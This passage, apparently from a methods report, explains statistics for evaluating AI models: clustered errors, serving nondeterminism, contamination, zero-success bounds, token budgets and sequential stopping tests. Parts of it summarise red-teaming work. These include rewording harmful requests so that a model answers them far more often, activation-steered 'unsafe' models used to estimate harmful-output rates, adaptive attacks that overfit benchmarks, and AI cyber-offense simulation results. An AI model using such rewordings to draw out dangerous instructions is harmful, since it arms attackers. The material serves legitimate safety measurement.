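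$$\text{correct}_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

The second part treats the categories as draws from a common distribution, and the model also estimates that distribution's mean μ and spread σ. The estimate for a category with few trials therefore uses data from the other categories and moves towards the common mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. The tester also supplies a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data.

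The package can also give each item its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which suits agent tests. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten repeats per task. On most tasks the model either always passed or always failed, and an analysis with task-specific pass rates fitted better than one without. In a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the intraclass correlation is 1/(α+β+1). The example with *r* = 0.6 and an average of 0.5 corresponds to α = β = 1/3, which concentrates the pass rates near 0 and 1.

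Hierarchical models are most useful when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole clusters at random and recomputes the result. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates.

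Partial pooling can also make safety tests understate a dangerous capability. If a model is weak in nine categories and dangerously strong in a tenth that has few trials, pooling moves the estimate for the tenth towards the other nine. More trials in that category shrink the effect.

Some of the differences between HiBayES and simpler methods come from weighting and have little to do with dependence. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47 percent of 1,257 coding items right and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average across all items is about 78 percent, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two domains, and its developers regard the plain average as an overestimate. Their view is reasonable if coding and reasoning should count equally, but the tester has to choose the weights, which can't be inferred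 from the data.

### Servers, caches and time limits

A hosted model's answer can depend on what other customers are doing because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

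A language model performs vast numbers of such additions for each token. To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up the sums. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes how a different batch can change which routine runs and the order in which it adds numbers, and so change the exact output for the same request. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that may differ too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of run-to-run differences. It builds on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), from Thinking Machines Lab.

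Software can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a fixed order takes extra work because the software can't adapt to the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) says this overhead applies to every request and suggests it is why providers mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Testers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can turn on deterministic inference, but customers of a hosted model usually can't.

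Batching probably adds noise without favouring right or wrong answers, since the direction of a rounding error should not depend on which answer is correct. It can still mislead a tester who sets the temperature to zero and sends ten repeats of an item within a minute when traffic is low. The batches may be so similar that all ten answers agree, when repeats spread over a busy day would have given a mixture. The tester then underestimates how much answers to the same item vary by chance.

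A cache causes a more extreme version of this error. If the provider stores the first response to an item and returns it for every repeat, ten trials give no more information than one. In the 100-item example, the results would show no variation within items, so the calculated standard error of benchmark accuracy would be zero. The true standard error would be about 3.2 points, because the model would have answered each item only once.

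Time limits cause failures to cluster, because many answers can exceed the limit when the server is slow. They can also make a whole family of models look worse than it is. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits one of Sarkar's own studies, in which this probably happened. The study asked models to extract the rules and conditions in a prompt, and an earlier version reported that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally inaccessible". All 27 logged attempts to use DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed.

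During the audit, Sarkar found that his program stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a connection failure. Many newer models write out long reasoning before answering. When he tested 11 models that were still available, one took 77.7 seconds to give a valid answer, which the old program would have discarded. A Zhipu model had also completed five runs in the original data, which contradicted the claim about Zhipu's models.

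Sarkar withdrew the finding. The time limit is his leading explanation, but he could not reproduce the failure because the provider had retired the DeepSeek model. If the time limit caused all 27 failures, together they carried little more information than one failure. Treating them as independent would have put the model's success rate below about 11 percent with 95 percent confidence.

The scoring code can have time limits too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 7.3 percent of runs failed because the submitted program took too long. Identical code can pass or fail depending on the judge's timing, and Zhou and colleagues count this variation as randomness in the model.

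### A shift that affects the whole session

Suppose a server fault lowers every pass rate by 2 points for one afternoon, and the tester runs the entire test that afternoon. The fault doesn't change the clustered standard errors, because they depend on how far each score is from the average, and both fall by the same amount. In a hierarchical model, the fault lowers the estimate of the tested model's overall ability. Luettgau and colleagues note that hierarchical models can compare runs separated in time, but this takes several sessions. With only one, the tester can't distinguish a bad afternoon from a weaker model.

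If session shifts have a standard deviation of σ<sub>s</sub> and the tester divides the trials evenly among *S* sessions, with every item in each, the benchmark variance becomes

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)(1-r)}{NK}$$

If σ<sub>s</sub> is 2 points, the standard error in the 100-item example is 2.2 points with one session and 1.2 with ten. The usual formula gives 1.0 in both cases. Running more trials in the same session reduces only the second term.

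Zhou and colleagues looked for dependence in their own data. If the provider had treated the five requests for a problem differently, pass rates would vary with the run number, but the largest gap was 0.8 points with one prompt and 1.4 with the other, both consistent with chance. Runs with neighbouring numbers also agreed no more often than other runs. The researchers concede that these checks can't detect drift over the hours a job takes, because they submitted all the requests for a model and prompt as one batch job. The run numbers were only labels, and the provider could have processed the requests in any order. The checks also can't detect a cached response that affects all five runs equally. They recommend that anyone testing independence record the time of each request or interleave requests.

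For a single model, interleaving means running every item once, then every item a second time, and so on, with the passes on different days. A bad hour then affects at most one trial of each item, whereas if all ten repeats of an item ran in a row, it could spoil every trial of a few items. Comparing scores across passes can also reveal shifts between sessions, but only large ones. Without such shifts, the ten scores in the example should have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points from chance alone. Shifts of 2 points would raise it only to 3.7, a difference that ten passes couldn't reliably detect.

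Interleaving helps more when the tester compares two versions. If the old version runs on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the difference between their scores includes two separate session shifts. With the same numbers, the standard error of that difference is 3.2 points. If the tester mixes runs of both versions in random order within each session, a shift that affects both equally cancels out, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. A fault on only one version's servers doesn't cancel out, and the main way to find it is to check the recorded times. A useful log includes the start and end times of every request, the provider, any errors and the raw answer.

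The old version also has to be available. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the provider withdrew four of the eight models he had ranked. He could still reanalyse their results because he had saved the raw outputs, but nobody can now run those models alongside a newer one.

### Items that influenced the model

Estimates of generalized accuracy rely on the assumption that the model is independent of the sampled items. Contamination, in which test questions or their answers end up in the training data, violates this assumption. If 20 of 100 items leak and the model's pass rate on them rises from 50 to 90 percent, the overall score rises from 50 to 58 percent, and the cause can't be identified from the interval. The benchmark accuracy is correct because the model has improved on those 100 items, but its ability on new ones may be unchanged. Updates make a change in score harder to interpret,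 because a version trained after the test's publication may have been trained on items that the previous version was not. Zhou and colleagues chose the newest problems they could find for this reason, though they acknowledge that recent problems can also leak.

Keeping the items secret prevents most contamination, but a developer who tests many versions and builds each new one on whatever raised the score still gradually selects for luck on those particular items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how large a test must be to withstand this. If someone fixes *m* models in advance, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of *m*. If each new model can depend on all earlier scores, the number can grow with the square root of *m* in the worst case. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies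 the square root by ten.

Data from ordinary practice are more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi cite replications of image-recognition benchmarks with fresh data, in which absolute scores shifted but relative progress between models largely held. They also cite an analysis of more than 100 contests on the data-science site Kaggle that found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt had offered an explanation. If developers react only to clear improvements over the best score so far, each test reveals little about the hidden items, so the number of items needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests.

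Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when a test reports many category scores. Versions can then set a record in some category much more often, and each new record reveals something about the items. The requirement is still logarithmic for a fixed number of categories, but it goes back to a square root once the number of categories grows with the logarithm of *m*.

Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. When the feedback included the category scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten in every category, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out items in 95 percent of trials. When the feedback included only new records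 in the overall score, this happened in 49 percent of trials. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than the number of versions a company releases. However, a company may score many more versions internally, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

An outside tester can limit the risk by keeping the items private and telling the developer as little as possible about individual categories. Comparing scores on old and new items is a direct but weak check. In the 100-item example, scores on the old items and on 100 new ones would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. In the attacks with category feedback, the gap was at most about 5 to 12 points in nine trials out of ten, depending on the benchmark, so a check with 100 new items would usually miss it.

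## What happens when the pass rate is near zero, near one, or not what the planner expected?

The standard-error formula, solved for *n*, gives the number of independent trials a planner needs for a guessed pass rate *p*:

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2}$$

Suppose a model solved 10 percent of a set of hard tasks, and the tester wants a standard error of 2 percentage points for the next version. At a 10 percent pass rate, the formula gives 225 trials. If the new version solves 40 percent, those 225 trials give a standard error of 3.3 points, and the tester would have needed 600 trials to get it down to 2.

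When the pass rate is near zero, the formula can give too few trials. At a pass rate of 0.1 percent, it gives only three trials for a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. The standard error needs to be small relative to the pass rate. For a standard error of a quarter of the pass rate, *n* is 16(1−*p*)/*p*, or about 1,600 trials at 1 percent and 16,000 at 0.1 percent.

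### Intervals near 0 and 1

The usual 95 percent interval assumes that the number of successes roughly follows a bell curve, which isn't true when nearly all trials end the same way. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), two of three models completed a security-testing task in all 18 runs, and the third, GPT-4o, completed it in 11 (61 percent). For 18 out of 18, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100 percent, even though 18 runs can't show that an agent never fails.

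The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probabilities of the possible counts instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which a result this high or higher would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the pass rate at which a result this low or lower would occur 2.5 percent of the time. A Bayesian alternative starts with a prior for the pass rate. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after *x* successes in *n* trials the pass rate follows a Beta(*x*+1, *n*−*x*+1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

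| Result | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 1.2% | 0.01 to 1.2% |
| 3 of 300 | −0.1 to 2.1% | 0.2 to 2.9% | 0.4 to 2.9% |
| 11 of 18 | 39 to 84% | 36 to 83% | 38 to 80% |
| 18 of 18 | 100 to 100% | 81 to 100% | 82 to 99.9% |

The choice of interval method matters little for GPT-4o but a great deal when the pass rate is near zero or one. If the true pass rate is 1 percent and a tester runs 100 trials, there is a 37 percent chance of no successes. The normal interval then contains only zero and misses the true value, so its coverage is about 63 percent instead of 95. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the true value at least 95 percent of the time if the trials are independent and share one pass rate, but it is usually wider than necessary.

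Applying the Beta posterior item by item can badly overestimate the pass rate on a very hard test. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, estimate each item's pass rate this way, by default with a uniform prior, and average the results. Suppose a model fails all five trials on each of 200 items. Each item's posterior mean is (0+1)/(5+2), or 14 percent, so the average is also 14 percent, with an interval of about 13 to 16 percent, even though the model failed all 1,000 trials. This happens because the prior in effect adds one success and one failure to every item. Rankings are unaffected, since Hariri and colleagues prove that their method orders models exactly as average accuracy does. A hierarchical model largely avoids the overestimate by pooling information across items.

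### No successes in *n* trials

Safety testers often see no successes at all. If the pass rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the pass rate at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 trials the bound is 1.0 percent. (The table gives 1.2 percent because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5 percent on each side.) The bound is approximately 3/*n*, so getting it down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials. No number of trials brings it to zero. In *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, Chang (2026) makes the same point about runs of failures, arguing that finite data never justify the claim that an event has probability zero.

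Now suppose the company replaced the snapshot after trial 150. Only 150 trials tested the new snapshot, so the upper bound on its pass rate is 1−0.05<sup>1/150</sup>, or 2.0 percent. The pooled result is still 0 out of 300, and 1.0 percent is still a valid bound on the average of the two snapshots' pass rates. But that average would be 1.0 percent if the old snapshot never succeeded and the new one succeeded 2.0 percent of the time.

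If the pass rate were in the middle of the range, the tester could look for a change by comparing the two halves of the run, but here both halves contain only failures. A new snapshot with a pass rate of 1.5 percent would still fail 150 times in a row about one time in ten. If the update came later, after trial 270, the new snapshot would have only 30 trials, and the upper bound on its pass rate would be 9.5 percent. The tester needs to learn the date of the change from another source. If the change came halfway through, the tester also needs another 150 trials on the new snapshot to bring the bound back to 1.0 percent.

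Repeated attempts at the same items also weaken the bound. If the 300 trials are five attempts at each of 60 items, the 1.0 percent bound applies only to benchmark accuracy. The bound for generalized accuracy can be as high as 4.9 percent, the same as for 60 independent trials.

### Success in *k* attempts

A small pass rate matters when someone can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

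$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At a pass rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 10 percent in ten attempts, 63 percent in 100 and 95 percent in 300. So a test with no successes in 300 trials can't rule out that an attacker with 100 tries would probably succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows for this in its early-stopping tool, which requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

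AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks show how quickly the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. The Decoder reported that in a simulation called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. If those are the true rates and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89 percent for GPT-5.5 and 97 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

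AISI then tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had solved Cooling Tower before. For The Last Ones, the Clopper-Pearson intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 are 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent, so that simulation alone is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result deserves similar caution, because ten straight failures are compatible with a pass rate as high as 26 percent.

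Using an average pass rate in the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. For example, if one of ten ways of asking for dangerous instructions always works and the other nine never do, the average pass rate is 10 percent, and the formula gives a 65 percent chance of success in ten attempts. But an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it ten times succeeds only 10 percent of the time, while one who tries all ten requests once is certain to succeed. The tester therefore has to calculate with each request's pass rate separately, then combine the results to match how the attacker would choose requests.

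A tester also can't tell from an average how many requests are dangerous. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own Beta posterior, which a tester can use to estimate how many prompts have a rate above some threshold.

For capability benchmarks, testers usually estimate success in *k* attempts separately for each item and then average over items, a measure known as pass@k. With *c* successes in *N* trials, the standard estimate for an item is the share of all possible sets of *k* trials that contain at least one success:

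$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is unbiased, but it varies widely when *k* is close to the number of trials, *N*. If both are 10, a single success moves a question's estimate from 0 to 100 percent. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each question of several mathematics contests. On one contest, rankings by pass@k took about 70 trials per question to stabilise, compared with 44 for average accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours average accuracy because the reference ranking was based on it, but the instability is still a good reason to use more than ten trials when estimating success in ten attempts.

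### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Running tens of thousands of trials per question is usually too expensive, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller samples and to make the rare event more common during testing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small set. Each query has an elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method converts each *p* to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among high scores

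$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

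The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Its average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method was too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line forecast. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

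An error of a factor of 50 is large for a release decision, but even a forecast that rough is informative when the alternative is "no failures seen". The forecast assumes that the linear trend continues beyond the data and that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, but they did not test such shifts. The forecast also depends on just ten queries, so a new snapshot that handles a few of them differently can change it substantially.

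In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make harmful answers more common during the test. They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

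To estimate such probabilities cheaply, the team alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples *k* answers from it, and corrects for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. If half the unsafe model's answers are harmful, but each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate such small probabilities from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time.

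Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. In one case, with Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent. The team could still use a random 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the unseen ones. Predicting real use is harder, because a random split probably puts versions of the same request in both groups.

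The team tried the method only on small models without extended reasoning. It also needs the model's weights, so an outside tester of a closed model has to use repeated sampling and the zero-success bound instead.

### The pass rate depends on the budget

A test also limits how long the model can work, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens or time. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models. They gave models far more tokens than usual, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed repeated submissions. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they ran six models five times per task with feedback on whether an answer was right, and five times without it.

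| Benchmark | Usual token budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

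The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Newer models also solved more tasks on every benchmark where the team compared generations. On three of the six, the extra tasks were clearly concentrated among the harder ones. A fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's capability more than an old one's.

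The clearest numbers come from cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses the 80 percent time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model succeeds at it 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the most advanced models. Those increases are proportionally similar, at roughly sixfold and sevenfold. The trend fitted to models from the past year is stronger evidence that newer models lose more from a smaller budget, because it was about 60 percent steeper at the larger one.

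The finding has limits. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in the study. The scoring also counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one, and scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks. In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's results on a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets helped agents unevenly on offensive security tasks and only a little on defensive ones. It applied lower spending limits to completed runs, which shows how a score depends on the budget without requiring new runs.

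A fixed token budget can go toward more attempts or longer ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget across ten separate attempts instead of using it on one long attempt, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse.

Other settings can matter even more than tokens. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of circuit design, the same base model passed between 8 and 72 percent of tasks within two hours, depending on its reasoning-effort setting. Extending the limit to six hours added 14 to 20 percentage points for the five model configurations compared. Under a time limit, a faster model can also generate more tokens. OpenAI's 40 percent speed-up of GPT-5.2 could therefore have raised scores on timed tests with no change in the weights.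 Comparing versions at the same token budget, and at several budgets, removes this effect of speed.

### When an update reaches the ceiling

When a model already passes nearly every item, improvement is hard to detect because the pass rate can rise only slightly. Suppose an update doubles the odds of success (successes divided by failures). If an item's pass rate was 50 percent, it rises to 67 percent, and detecting the difference four times out of five at the usual 5 percent significance level takes about 130 independent trials per version. If the pass rate was 98 percent, it rises only to 99 percent, and detecting the difference equally reliably takes about 2,400 trials per version.

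AISI has run into this with its shorter cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. Keeping the cap preserves some separation between models, but the test then measures what they can do under a tight token limit, which may not be what a safety tester needs to know.

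METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can complete, which it calls their time horizon. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, Understanding AI reported, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence of its upper limit. The estimate also depends on the curve METR fits to the data. For recent models, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50 percent time horizon by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

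Adding longer tasks helps for a while. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for newer models. By its February progress report, METR considered the expanded collection nearly saturated too.

Easy items that a model has always passed are still useful for detecting a decline. If an update lowers the pass rate on these items to 95 percent, 100 independent trials will include at least one failure more than 99 percent of the time. Such declines happen. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the collection. Dropping all saturated items saves money but removes the cheapest way to notice these declines.

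## When can a test stop early and still be valid?

A sequential test checks results as they arrive and stops once they meet a preset rule, so the planner doesn't have to guess the pass rate. A shorter run also leaves less time for the model to change. At the average rate in the log-probability study, the chance of a change is about 3 percent over two weeks and 0.7 percent over three days.

A stopping rule has to account for repeated checks of the results, and its error rates are usually calculated for a model that stays the same throughout the test.

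### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time if the tester runs it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose a model's true pass rate is still 80 percent after an update, and the tester checks every 100 trials whether the score differs significantly from 80 percent. The score varies by chance, so each additional check raises the probability of a false alarm. A tester who stops at the first significant difference doesn't run the further trials that would shrink it.

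With evenly spaced checks and roughly normal scores, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 percent for one check to 14 percent for five, 19 percent for ten and 25 percent for twenty. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm. Confidence intervals have the same problem. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) simulated 10,000 runs of up to 100,000 random draws each. The share of runs in which the ordinary 95 percent interval had missed the true mean at least once kept growing with the number of draws.

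One remedy, common in clinical trials, is to fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. Under Pocock's version of this group sequential test, a tester who plans five checks can stop at any of them if the difference reaches 2.41 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to saved results from 206 models that answer questions about images. Stopping when the interval reached 2.5 points on either side of the score would have saved 80 percent of the trials. Stopping when further trials barely narrowed the interval would have saved 44 percent but lost 0.13 points of precision. Comparisons between models more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40 percent of the benchmark, while those between models less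 than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of it.

The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, and Arviv and colleagues did not correct for the many pairs they compared. It also requires independent observations, roughly normal scores and a preset number of checks. Ho and Thomas (2026) point out in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* that a tester who adds checks because a trend looks promising loses the guarantee. The experiment used answers already on file, so it couldn't show what happens when a model changes partway through.

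### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for quality control that lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses two pass rates, one good enough and one too low, and tracks which explains the results better.

Let the good rate be 0.90 and the bad rate 0.80. The tester accepts a 5 percent chance of failing a good model and a 10 percent chance of passing a bad one. The running ratio is the probability of the results so far at a pass rate of 0.80, divided by their probability at 0.90:

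$$R=\left(\frac{0.80}{0.90}\right)^{\text{passes}}\times\left(\frac{0.20}{0.10}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

The ratio starts at 1. Each successful trial multiplies it by 0.889, and each failed trial doubles it. Wald's boundaries come from the two error rates:

- The model fails the test if *R* reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05 = 18.
- The model passes the test if *R* falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.105.
- Otherwise, the tester runs another trial.

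After 19 straight successes, *R* is 0.107, just above the lower boundary. After 20 it is 0.095, so the test ends. Five straight failures also end the test, because *R* is then 32. One failure cancels about six successes, so a model with one failure needs 25 successes to pass.

The test stays valid even if the ratio is checked after every trial. If the true pass rate is 0.90, the expected multiplier is 0.90 × 0.889 + 0.10 × 2 = 1, so the ratio doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that starts at 1, can't go below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1/18 chance, or 5.6 percent, of ever reaching 18. If the true rate is 0.80, the same argument applied to 1/*R* limits the chance of passing to 10.5 percent. These limits are slightly above the 5 and 10 percent targets, but the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, which brings both error rates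 below their targets in this example.

By Wald's approximation, the test averages about 54 trials when the true pass rate equals either of the two named rates. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 100. This reduction of just under half is close to the median of 45.5 percent that Ho and Thomas report for a related test in product experiments at the software company Atlassian. The test takes longest when the true pass rate is between the two named rates. At a pass rate of about 0.85 it averages 80 trials, and some runs go well past 100, so testers usually set a maximum.

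*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent has become worse, and works through the same pair of pass rates. It gives expected lengths of 52 trials for the good agent and 34 for the bad one, but its formulas yield about 54 for both. In its experiments, which totaled 7,605 trials across five models and three kinds of task, the test needed 78 percent fewer trials than a fixed-size design. In the example above, a saving that large requires a model whose pass rate is well above or below both named rates. A model that never fails passes after 20 trials instead of 100, and one with a pass rate of 60 percent typically fails the test after about 15.

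*AgentAssay* guarantees Wald's pair of error rates only if the trials are independent. Bhardwaj also claims savings of up to 100 percent, but those come from reanalysing recorded runs, and recordings of an old version can't show how a new one behaves.

### What an update does to the ratio test

Suppose the model succeeds in its first fifteen trials, and then an update lowers its pass rate from 0.90 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.171 at that point, so five more successes in a row are enough to pass. The updated model has a 0.80<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent, chance of achieving this. It can also fail a trial or two and still pass later, which brings its total chance of passing to about 57 percent.

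The tester had accepted a 10 percent chance of passing a bad model, but that figure assumes the ratio starts at 1. Here the old model's fifteen straight successes have already moved the ratio most of the way to a pass. A model with a pass rate of 0.80 from the beginning could reach the same ratio by luck, but it succeeds fifteen times in a row only 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a model at 0.90. Averaged over all possible results of the first fifteen trials, a model that drops to 0.80 after them passes about a quarter of the time, two and a half times the planned rate.

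An update can also cause the test to fail a good model. If the old model was bad and the ratio has climbed to 16, a single unlucky failure by the new model is enough.

Bhardwaj opens his paper with an agent whose accuracy falls from 93 to 71 percent when a provider silently updates the model between Monday and Wednesday. Wald's test suits that situation if the tester starts a new run on Wednesday, but it doesn't protect against the change if a run that began on Monday is still going.

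### Confidence sequences

Wald's test answers a yes-or-no question. A tester who wants an estimate of the pass rate can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability:

$$P(\text{the interval after trial } t \text{ contains the true value, for every } t)\ge 0.95$$

An ordinary 95 percent interval has the same guarantee for only one value of *t*, chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the results after every trial and stop for any reason, including that the interval is narrow enough or lies entirely above a threshold.

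The price is a wider interval. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, derive a version that is nearly as simple as the ordinary formula and approximately valid in large samples. After *t* trials with standard deviation σ, the interval extends on either side of the average by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(t\rho^2+1)}{t^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{t\rho^2+1}}{\alpha}}$$

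Here α is 0.05 for a 95 percent sequence. The tester chooses ρ in advance to make the interval as tight as possible around the expected length of the test. For a pass rate of 80 percent and a sequence tuned to 1,000 trials, the widths are:

| Trials | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.8 points | ± 15.3 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points | ± 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.8 points | ± 1.3 points |

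Near the sample size it is tuned for, the sequence needs about 2.4 times as many trials to reach the same width, so it saves trials only if the tester would otherwise have run far more than necessary.

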